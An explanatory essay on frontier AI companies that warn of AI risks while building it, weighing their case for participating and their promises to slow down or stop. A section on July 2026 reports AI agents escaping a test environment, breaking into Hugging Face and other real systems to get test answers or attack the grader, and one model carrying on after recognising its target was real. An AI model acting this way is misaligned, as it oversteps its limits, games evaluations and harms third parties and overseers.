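# Building AI While Warning of Its Dangers: How to Judge the Argument and the Safety Promises

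## The companies that build AI and warn about it

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta all do this, and Safe Superintelligence, a younger and smaller company, set out to do it. Most of these companies were founded by people who said AI could do enormous damage and proposed to build it themselves so that it would turn out well.

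An AI model is a large program. Instead of writing it line by line, engineers choose its general design and then train it, adjusting it automatically using huge amounts of text, images and computer code until it performs well. OpenAI (2015) wrote in its founding announcement that such designs "can twist themselves into a wide range of algorithms", depending on the data. Because a model's behaviour comes from training, its makers learn what it can do largely by trying it. A company tests the trained model, restricts what it will do for users, sells access to it and invests in training the next one. Many current products are agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

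The simplest danger that company leaders describe is misuse, in which a person or government uses a working system to do harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives cyberattacks and bioterrorism as examples. He also warned of repression by autocratic states in an earlier essay, from January 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*.

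Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, is a different kind of danger because it doesn't require an ill-intentioned user. It could result from a failure of alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. A weak system with slightly wrong aims is a nuisance that people can switch off. The leaders worry about a system with wrong aims that is also capable enough to get around the people in charge.

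Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing a growing share of building their successors. It would make every other danger arrive sooner and leave less time to prepare. Amodei writes that it has begun across the industry, including at his own company, and that if unchecked, it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. He also warns of a race to the bottom, in which competitors cut back on safety because each fears being overtaken.

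The leaders differ on how likely a disaster is, and their estimates are personal judgements that nobody can check against a record. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, puts the risk of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. Some people have dismissed such warnings as marketing, arguing that calling a product dangerous enough to end the world implies that it is powerful.

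### The foundings, 2010 to 2024

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. According to NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, Legg talked very candidly about the risks of AI in a 2011 interview with Less Wrong, an online forum. He ranked it there as the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million and agreed, as part of the deal, to set up an ethics and safety board. Three years later the Guardian was still asking where the board was, in *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*

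OpenAI followed in December 2015 as a nonprofit, and its backers committed $1 billion. Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk were co-chairs, and Ilya Sutskever was research director. The founders wrote that it was equally hard to imagine how much human-level AI could benefit society and how much damage it could do "if built or used incorrectly". They wanted a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest, and described their work as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

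One phrase of that announcement has since changed. Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) reproduced the text on the day, with the founders wanting AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) has the same words. The page on OpenAI's own site now has "as possible", without "safely". This small edit is poor evidence about anyone's conduct, but it is a good reason to read company promises in dated copies. OpenAI's funding changed much more. By the summer of 2023 it had raised over $11 billion, the vast majority from Microsoft, as Vox reported at the time.

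Seven people left OpenAI in 2021 to start Anthropic under Dario Amodei. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), they feared that OpenAI, under Altman, was not on a path to develop AI safely. The founders told Vox that they wanted a company that put safety first from the start, and they believed serious safety research required experimenting on the most advanced models. Anthropic released its model Claude in early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

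Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months, and in July he announced xAI, whose stated purpose was to understand the universe. He proposed to make AI safe by making it as curious and truth-seeking as possible, on the unusual theory that such a system would find humanity too interesting to destroy.

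Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and announced Safe Superintelligence a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The founders said the company would build only one product, a safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that its business model would shield the work from short-term commercial pressure. They also planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

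Meta has no founding story of this sort, since it was already a social media giant when it took up AI. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has argued against the others' alarm. In a July 2026 Wall Street Journal article, he called it dangerous to believe that only an extreme concentration of power can make AI safe, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78*.

Founders or former staff of OpenAI started Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. Concern about safety has so far increased the number of companies developing AI.

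### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) gives the date, and the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists the signatories.

The heads of three frontier developers signed: Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Altman of OpenAI and Amodei of Anthropic. So did Suleyman, by then chief executive of Inflection AI, and Emad Mostaque, chief executive of Stability AI. Sutskever, Legg and the xAI co-founders Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu also signed. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post announcing the text, remarked on Meta's absence.

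The organisers kept the statement short to make severe risks easier to talk about and to show how many experts took them seriously. It did both well. But it did not commit signatories to anything, such as slowing down, spending more on safety or accepting inspection, so they could keep training new models without contradicting it.

### July 2026: agents attack outside systems during tests

For three years after the statement, the public argument about loss of control dealt mostly with systems that did not exist yet. That changed on 16 July 2026, when Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous attacker had got into its systems. Days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack.

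OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with their usual restrictions removed, in an environment that should have had no internet connection. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a target nobody had given them. According to the Center for AI Safety, they did this to get the answers to the test. Amodei, writing in September with more information, described an attempt to break into the "grader", the program that scored their performance. In both accounts, the models went far outside their instructions to do well on the test.

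Besides Hugging Face, the agents entered the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and a user's account on another service, which OpenAI did not name, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). No one was hurt, and Amodei calls the economic damage minimal. He considers it a mistake to take comfort from that, because he thinks a more capable group of agents with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage.

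Axios also reported that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, almost three weeks before Hugging Face went public. On-call staff investigated and decided that the test did not need to stop. This detail bears most on how far to trust a developer's internal safeguards, because the alarm worked and people overrode it. Nolan reported that researchers later found OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier episode, in which its agents took over a German programming wiki and made more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI (2026) brought in outside reviewers for the Hugging Face breach, including the evaluation organisation METR.

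The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. In the most serious one, a model took login credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published malicious code that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 outside machines, and a security company lost credentials as a result. In the third, a model broke into one company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

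Anthropic argued that its case differed from OpenAI's because its models had not forced their way out of the test environment. A configuration mistake had left the test machines connected to the internet, but the instructions told the models there was no connection, so they treated real companies as part of the exercise. The company therefore described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

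That reading fits much of what Anthropic published, but not all of it. In the most serious case, the older model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, and it carried on in all four runs. No one noticed the intrusions for months. The two organisations Anthropic initially reached had not detected them, and Anthropic found them only because a competitor's disclosure prompted it to look.

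### September 2026: the company heads call for a slower pace

Anthropic called for a slowdown in June, and on 28 July more than a thousand employees of frontier developers published a letter asking the US government to support ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. Amodei signed it, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026). On 9 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly.

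Three days later Amodei published his essay. He asked the industry to pace itself by slowing the gains in AI capability, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. He wrote that this idea had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that the start of recursive self-improvement and the attack on Hugging Face had since changed his mind.

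The heads of the three largest rivals answered the same day. Altman agreed and, like Amodei, promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis was more guarded, saying the direction was correct but the "details need working through". The whole exchange took nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

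These bitter competitors had not agreed like this before, and their agreement is some evidence that the worry is sincere, since slower progress could cost each of them money. But only the promise about evaluators was specific enough to check later. The rest depended on the companies acting together, and The Business Times pointed out that nobody knew whether competition law would allow that.

### November 2026: Anthropic sells shares to the public

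Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The company and its seven founders had sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion, the largest stock market listing in history. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, and the shares rose 17 per cent on the first day, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Vox had reported a valuation of $4.1 billion in the summer of 2023.

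The founders sold more than 23 million shares, as WGCU reported, worth roughly $1.9 billion at the offer price. Amodei said at the exchange that the money "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". On the eve of the listing, a group of researchers and public figures had called the company reckless, as The National reported. Both sides could cite the same figures. A rich company can pay for more safety research and has less need to cut corners to survive. It also has public shareholders, who bought at a price that assumes very fast growth, and its quarterly revenue had gone from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year.

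Anyone thinking of working for, buying from, investing in or regulating one of these companies therefore has two questions to answer. Is the world safer with these developers at the frontier than without them, as the companies argue? And can outsiders rely on the companies' safety promises when keeping them becomes expensive?

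## Stating the argument for building a dangerous technology

The companies claim that the world is safer with them at the frontier than without them. Their leaders have defended this claim for more than ten years in essays, interviews and company charters, and they usually leave some of the steps unsaid. Amodei came closest to a complete version in November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls asking himself, before Anthropic existed, whether he should work on AI at all, and explains what persuaded him. With the missing steps filled in, his reasoning has five premises:

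1. The benefits of advanced AI are very large.
2. If this company doesn't build it, others will.
3. How dangerous AI turns out to be depends on how people build it.
4. By taking part, this company lowers the total risk from everyone's AI.
5. If the company found that it could not build AI safely, it would stop.

Most critics accept some of these premises and reject others. Listing them separately makes it easier to see where a founder and a critic disagree, and what evidence would bear on the disagreement.

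### Benefits, rivals and the value of care

Amodei trained as a biologist, and many of the benefits he describes are medical. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, point to scientific discovery, new treatments and defence against cyberattacks in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November. These forecasts come from people who sell the technology, and nobody will be able to check the largest of them for years.

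Amodei mentions the premise about rivals almost in passing, when he refers to the "sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI. In September he wrote that holding back either deprives people of the benefits or puts AI in the hands of authoritarian powers. Those two outcomes exclude each other. If nobody else builds the technology, people lose the benefits but also escape the danger. If somebody else builds it, people get both the benefits and the danger, though the technology may be managed less well.

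Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects the premise. He argues that financial incentives shape any new technology and that regulation changes those incentives, so no particular future for AI is inevitable. Whether he is right depends on facts about rivals, chips and governments, not on a founder's sincerity.

Amodei defends the premise about care at the greatest length. He objects to describing AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon, he writes, depends on the safeguards its developer adds and how well the developer tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can look inside it, and whether the developer holds it back when something looks wrong. He thinks people can make the risks very small with the right choices.

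Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI at thezvi, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Amodei has also given a reason to doubt it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he called training "more an art than a science" and closer to growing something than building it. He listed deception, blackmail and scheming among the behaviours researchers had already seen in AI systems. If developers can't predict what training will produce, being careful can reduce the danger only so far.

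The security incidents of July 2026 support both views. Anthropic had mistakenly left its test machines connected to the internet, which a more careful company could have avoided. But one of its models recognised that it was attacking a real system and carried on, and a better checklist would not have changed that behaviour.

### Four ways that taking part could lower the total risk

Developers may be right that care matters but wrong that their own presence helps. The founders describe four ways it might help, and each needs its own evidence.

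One argument for building the technology is that some safety research requires the strongest models. Amodei compares studying alignment in the 2023 models, which could barely deceive or hack, to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says researchers are learning a great deal from today's models. He adds that good AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against careless or malicious ones.

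This route is working if frontier developers make safety discoveries that academics could not have made on older or freely available models, and if other companies use those discoveries. Anthropic's founders gave the need for advanced models as a reason to start the company, but by Amodei's own account, the models of its first years were of little use for studying the worst dangers. The founders can reply that they had to be at the frontier early to be there when the research became useful. The case for those early years then depends on the value of the research done since.

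Safety researchers may also be able to get the same access without building a rival model. An embedded evaluator, an outside reviewer who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's, can study the strongest models there. If companies gave these reviewers everything they promised, safety researchers would have less need to found or join a frontier developer. Mowshowitz writes that companies have so far given less, partly to protect their intellectual property.

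A company can also influence its rivals by example. Amodei hopes that one company's good practice will push rivals to match it, which he calls the race to the top. He says Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom chose it because of some responsible practice. He asks those people to tell the companies they turned down what the practice was, and he says those companies almost always take much more interest in it afterward. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

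To confirm this, an outsider would look for a practice that one company adopted first, that rivals adopted soon afterwards, and that they kept once it became expensive. Altman matched Amodei's promise of embedded evaluators within hours of Amodei's essay, which fits the beginning of that pattern. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, and the company needed to show that it was responding, so Amodei's example may not have been the main cause. Mowshowitz also suggests that rivals may get a false impression of what recruits care about, because candidates who want to work at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever practice it is known for.

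A company that pushes its rivals toward better safety practices also pushes them to move faster. Amodei admits that the race to the top works better from the front, and that being in front accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that rivals copy the race to superintelligence along with the safety practices. He notes that Amodei also says a company can improve rivals' practices from second place, though less strongly, which weakens the case for leading.

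Influencing policy is a third possible route. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had helped pass laws in California and New York requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures, and had supported a similar one in Illinois. He argued that it was time for binding rules modelled on those for aviation. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed.

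The best evidence for this route would be a law that passed because a frontier developer supported it and that forces the developer to do something it otherwise wouldn't. Disclosure laws are weak evidence, since they mostly require a company like Anthropic to publish what it already writes. A power to block releases would be much stronger evidence. What a proposal leaves out also matters. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*, the bill Anthropic proposed applies only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake.

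Finally, a developer that is ahead can use part of its lead for caution, for example by delaying a model to test it for longer, without falling behind a less careful rival. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead for its mission. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

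To judge such a delay, an outsider needs to know how large the lead was, how long the delay lasted, what the staff did with the time, and whether rivals slowed down too. A company gives up nothing if it would have had to delay anyway because its chips were late or its model was performing badly. A company also needs a lead to delay without falling behind its rivals. Amodei now asks companies and governments to slow down together, which suggests he doesn't think any one developer is far enough ahead to gain the time by slowing down alone.

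He applies the same reasoning to countries. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he opposes any slowdown that would let China overtake the United States and its allies. He therefore pairs pacing with limits on selling advanced chips to China and stronger protection against model theft. If those limits fail, there is less time for caution.

### The decision rule

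Suppose that a company cared only about avoiding disaster. It would compare two probabilities:

- P(in): the chance that anyone's AI causes a disaster if the company takes part
- P(out): the chance that anyone's AI causes a disaster if the company stays out

If risk is the only consideration, building is justified only if P(in) is lower than P(out). Amodei accepts this standard, writing that Anthropic's approach could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world without the company.

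Both probabilities cover every developer's models, so a company can't pass the test just by showing that it is more careful than its rivals. It could be the most careful company in the industry and still fail, because it adds a competitor or makes dangerous capabilities arrive sooner. It could also have accidents of its own and pass, if it made other developers much safer.

P(out) also depends on what the founders would do if they weren't building. They might join a rival, work for a regulator, or campaign for a ban. Comparing building with doing nothing makes building look better than it is.

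Counting the benefits changes the calculation. Measure every outcome against a world that never builds advanced AI, and give that world a score of zero. Call the value of the benefits B, the size of the loss in a disaster L, and the chance of disaster p. The expected value is then:

(1 − p) × B − p × L

Now suppose B is 10 and L is 200, so a disaster is twenty times as bad as the benefits are good. Without the company, the chance of disaster is 10 per cent. If the company joins, it is more careful than anyone else, but the extra competition raises the total chance to 11 per cent.

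| Case | Chance of disaster | Benefits | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company stays out | 10% | 10 | 0.90 × 10 − 0.10 × 200 = −11.0 |
| Company takes part, same benefits | 11% | 10 | 0.89 × 10 − 0.11 × 200 = −13.1 |
| Company takes part, larger benefits | 11% | 13 | 0.89 × 13 − 0.11 × 200 = −10.4 |

If the benefits are the same whether or not a company builds, they don't affect the decision, and staying out is still better because its risk is lower. This is a problem for any argument that relies on both the size of the benefits and the certainty that others will build. If rivals would deliver the cures anyway, a company can take credit only for what it adds, such as making them arrive sooner or reach more people.

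If the company does add something, as in the last row, building can be right even though it makes a disaster more likely, but this depends heavily on how bad a disaster would be. With a loss of 1,000, staying out is again better, at −91 compared with about −98 for building. People who think the harm of human extinction far outweighs any benefit will therefore end up close to the rule based on risk alone.

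All three scores are below zero, so in this example the world would do better if nobody built advanced AI. With benefits of 10, building is better than not building only when the chance of disaster is below about 4.8 per cent. A company can therefore be right to build, given what its rivals are doing, even when everyone would be better off if all the companies stopped.

Mowshowitz asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included every relevant party, a question Mowshowitz credits to the writer Scott Alexander. Amodei has called a pause infeasible and undesirable for three reasons: authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. A pause that included everyone would remove only the worry about authoritarian states.

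### The promise to stop

In the November essay, Amodei wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, and added in a parenthesis that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". OpenAI published a similar promise the same day. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, Altman and Brockman wrote that it would be better to give up on superintelligence altogether than to build it and lose human control. They said every frontier developer should be willing to make the same promise.

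The promises apply under different conditions. Anthropic would stop if its leaders no longer believed that AI could be built safely. OpenAI's promise covers only superintelligence, so the company could train many more powerful models without breaking it. In both cases, the people who would have to notice that the condition had been met are those who most want to continue. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei expects that he would notice if safe building were impossible and then act on it. Diario TI, drawing on another outlet, notes that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would verify compliance, or what would happen to companies that didn't comply.

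The promise to stop also conflicts with the rest of the argument. Suppose a company believes that others will build AI anyway and that its own presence lowers the total risk. If it then learns that it can't make AI safe, by the same reasoning it should still continue, because leaving would put less careful rivals in the lead. Stopping makes sense only if the company's presence no longer helps, or if its departure would persuade others to stop too. A company that means its promise should be able to explain which of these it expects.

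Altman has suggested a stricter standard than the decision rule. Asked in September about a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone, he said he didn't know how anyone could make such an estimate, but that whether the figure was 10, eight or six, companies must act so that they are not taking any such risk, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman* (2026). The decision rule lets a company accept a 10 per cent risk if staying out would make it 11, but Altman's standard does not. He believes the companies can meet his standard, but OpenAI would have to show that the risk is far below six per cent, and nobody yet knows how to measure it.

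The pauses of autumn 2026 show that both companies will make some sacrifices for safety. But the pauses are only weak evidence about whether either company would stop permanently, because they were temporary and both companies always intended to resume.

### Which premises each developer relies on

The table shows how much the leaders' own statements rely on each premise. "Not argued" means the leader does not use the premise to justify building, regardless of what the company's safety policy contains.

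| Developer | Large benefits | Others will build it | Care changes the danger | Taking part lowers total risk | Would stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Amodei) | Yes, mainly medical | Yes, including authoritarian states | Yes, the centre of the case | Yes, by all four routes | Yes, if it decided that safe building was impossible |
| OpenAI (Altman, Brockman) | Yes | Partly: countries need the best systems | Yes, through shared limits | Yes, by being at the cutting edge | Yes, for superintelligence that people can't control |
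| Google DeepMind (Hassabis) | Yes, mainly scientific | Yes, as a reason for its speed | Yes | Little argued | Would back a pause that everyone joined |
| xAI (Musk) | Yes | Yes, the main reason | Yes, through a curious, truthful AI | Partly, as an alternative to rivals | Not argued |
| Meta (Zuckerberg) | Yes | Not argued | Yes, by spreading power widely | Partly, by preventing concentration | Not argued |
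| Safe Superintelligence (Sutskever) | Yes | Yes, several at about the same time | Yes, by keeping safety ahead | Partly, by avoiding market pressure | Not argued |

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, gave an early version of the case for taking part in AI development. It held that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough, so OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities. The charter also made the unusual promise that OpenAI would stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building human-level AI first. In November 2026 Altman and Brockman instead described a competitive industry in which many companies succeed, with common safety standards. They also wrote that countries have a growing stake in the most capable systems.

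Hassabis puts more weight on science than on the race. Google DeepMind's best-known success is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and won him a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024. He told the Guardian in August 2025 that, given the choice, he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer and done more work like AlphaFold. In a January 2026 interview at Davos, he said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. This conditional commitment leaves Google free to continue for as long as anyone else does.

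Musk relies mostly on the premise about rivals. He said in June 2025 that he had put off working on AI until he realised it was happening with or without him, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. This explains why he joined, but not why joining would make anyone safer. A month later he said that AI would probably turn out well, and that if it didn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it. After Amodei's September essay he said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back a release would reduce misuse by customers but do much less about a dangerous model inside a company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, did so during a test.

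Zuckerberg's reasoning runs the other way. Because he objects to concentrated power, a larger number of builders is for him a form of safety.

Sutskever's initial plan differed from all of these. Safe Superintelligence described itself on its website as a "straight-shot" laboratory, which would sell nothing until its single product was ready. Such a company has no earlier product launches to rush, but it also gives up most of the ways of influencing its rivals, since they can't copy practices they never see.

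By November 2025 Sutskever was less sure about going straight to superintelligence. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether that was still the plan, he answered "Maybe". He still saw merit in staying out of what he called the rat race, but gave two reasons the plan might change. Superintelligence might take a long time, and there was value in putting the most powerful AI where people could see it. He argued that seeing a system do something persuades people, whereas essays about future AI don't. He had come to place more importance on releasing AI gradually and in advance, and said that even going straight to superintelligence would end in a gradual release. He also thought it would help if someone could cap the power of the strongest systems, though he didn't know how.

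The need for funding has since put pressure on the original plan as well. The company had raised $3 billion when Sutskever spoke to Patel. In July 2026 Nvidia announced a partnership to speed up the company's growth, and Sutskever said the company had research "worthy of scaling up". Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* reports that Nvidia invested another $5 billion, bringing the total to $8 billion. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported in August that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. That claim is an estimate, and Sutskever has not commented. But the company depends on outside investors for its computing power, so it still faces commercial pressure, from shareholders instead of customers.

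### Two opposite ways of rejecting the argument

Some critics think the founders exaggerate the danger. Jensen Huang, a founder of Nvidia, has called the fears a distraction and no reason for new regulation, according to Tom's Hardware. He also said that "we have to shut the labs down" if their models prove unsafe, and that developers would face enormous civil and criminal liability for any damage. Huang's position therefore also includes a promise to stop, but the courts would enforce it after something went wrong. That works for harms that leave someone to sue, but not for the disasters that worry the founders most.

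Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He argues that today's language models lack the understanding and planning that a dangerous system would need, and that engineers will design better systems with limits built in. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of fear-mongering to win regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they were meant to restrain. Even if Anthropic had that motive, the danger could still be real.

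If these critics are right, the founders' argument is unnecessary. Companies should build AI for its benefits, as they would any other useful product, and a special safety mission is at best a waste of money. Amodei concedes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that there is some chance the critics are right. But he rejects the view that AI systems will simply do as their makers ask, because researchers have seen too many cases in which they didn't. The attack on Hugging Face has since added a serious case outside the laboratory. The agents in that attack pursued a goal across several organisations' computers, which also makes LeCun's point about planning harder to defend. Whether such failures will stay small is still an open question, because none has yet caused a catastrophe.

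Other critics think the technology is too dangerous for anyone to build. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers grow AI systems without being able to choose what those systems will want. They argue that a superintelligence produced with anything like current methods would have strange aims and kill everyone while pursuing them, so it makes little difference which company builds it. They want an international agreement to halt the work.

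Amodei replies that this treats a loose argument about incentives as a proof. He says that people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often neat stories about its behaviour turn out to be wrong. He disputes the assumption that a model will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, because research at Anthropic has found that models take on a wide range of humanlike motives and personalities from the text they learn from. He accepts a milder version of the argument, that models that are capable, persistent and hard to control could do terrible things for many reasons, and that nobody needs to know the reason in advance to worry. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz thinks that Amodei is weakest when he describes people more worried than himself, and sometimes comes close to attacking a straw man.

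Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, disputes the premise that others will build it anyway. He argues that no government, including China's, gains from building a system it can't control, so a ban on developing superintelligence could hold. His institute organised the 2023 pause letter that Musk signed. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for such a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and the public strongly supports it. Some American politicians have taken up the idea. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 20-year prison term for developing superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware.

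For someone who wants a ban, the decision rule has to include each new developer's effect on politics. A well-funded company that warns of extinction and keeps building may persuade governments that the danger is real. But it may also persuade them that the danger is manageable, and give thousands of employees and shareholders a reason to oppose a ban. Founders who leave this second effect out of P(in) underestimate the risk of taking part.

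The founders' case is strongest when the danger is moderate. Careful builders have little to protect people from if AI is nearly harmless, and they can't prevent disaster if it is nearly certain whoever builds AI. Amodei wrote in January that with decisive and careful action "our odds are good", and earlier put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25 per cent. Both statements put the danger in the range where a careful developer could make a difference. A reader who thinks the danger is much lower or much higher can reject the argument without doubting the founders' sincerity.

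## Testing the claim that someone else would build it anyway

Of the founders' premises, the one people outside the companies repeat most often is that others will build AI anyway, but they mean different things by it. An engineer means that another engineer would take the job, a founder that another company would fill the gap in the market, and a politician that another country, usually China, would get there first. These are all claims about replaceability, or how far others would do the same work if a person, company or country withdrew. One can be true while another is false. A company might replace an engineer within a month even if no rival could replace the company.

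| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Another employee would take my job | Many qualified applicants | Posts that stay empty or go to much weaker candidates |
| Another company would fill our place | Rivals that speed up when one developer delays | Rivals that keep the same pace, or slow down too |
| Another country would get there first | A small gap and a government determined to close it | A large gap, or a government with other aims |

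### The chemist and the weapons laboratory

Philosophers have argued about the employee's claim for fifty years. Bernard Williams described the best-known case in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, is in poor health and can't find work. His wife's job strains the family, which includes small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the research will continue, and the post will go to another young chemist without George's scruples, who would probably push the work harder.

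Under utilitarianism, the right act is the one with the best overall results. George should therefore accept the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams doubts that this is the right answer, and he objects to how quickly utilitarians reach it. He thinks each person is specially responsible for what he does, rather than for what other people do. If George refuses, the keen chemist's work is still that chemist's own project, but a utilitarian would hold George responsible for it as a result of his refusal.

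AI founders argue, like the older chemist, that it is better for them to do the work than someone less scrupulous. But George would do some good by working less hard than his rival. A frontier developer can't do that for long without falling behind its rivals, so it has to make AI safer in some other way.

Jonathan Glover answered Williams in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He sees that the excuse would permit even working as a hired killer, since someone else will always be willing to do it. But he thinks an act's results determine whether it is right, so he can't simply rule the excuse out. Instead he looks for results that it leaves out.

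A scientist who turns down weapons work can look for more useful research that the other applicants might not do. Refusing on principle may also change what colleagues think of the field, and it lets the scientist campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job intending to work slowly has to deceive everyone around him, and may find it hard to stop deceiving people in the rest of his life.

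Glover admits that these considerations don't always settle the matter. He accepts the excuse in some cases, such as when a scientist has no influence, a large family and no other prospects, and so might be right to take the job. He thinks a person who refuses only to keep his own hands clean gives too much weight to his own virtue, and that other people are worse off for it.

The founders of AI companies have less claim to the excuse than George does. They had other good jobs to choose from. Their choices are also more likely to influence others. Williams sets aside the possibility that others would copy George, because hardly anyone would know what he had done. But many people know what AI founders do, and some follow them, as the founders of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence followed those of OpenAI.

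MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, turned the argument into career advice. If a charity doctor saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, her taking the job saves only one life a week. The same reasoning can excuse work in a harmful industry, as long as the worker does no more harm than a replacement would. MacAskill's example is Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran his munitions factories for the Nazis inefficiently and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. MacAskill accepts for the sake of argument that George, the chemist in Bernard Williams's example, may have good reason to refuse weapons work because it violates his deepest commitments.

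A year later the careers charity that MacAskill had co-founded apologised for oversimplifying the idea. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) pointed out that the argument shows that a person's true effect is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller, and even half of a large harm is a large harm. Skilled posts may stay empty, and the best applicant may be much better than the next. The person who would otherwise have taken the job does something else, which also has effects. The charity advised people to ask an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them.

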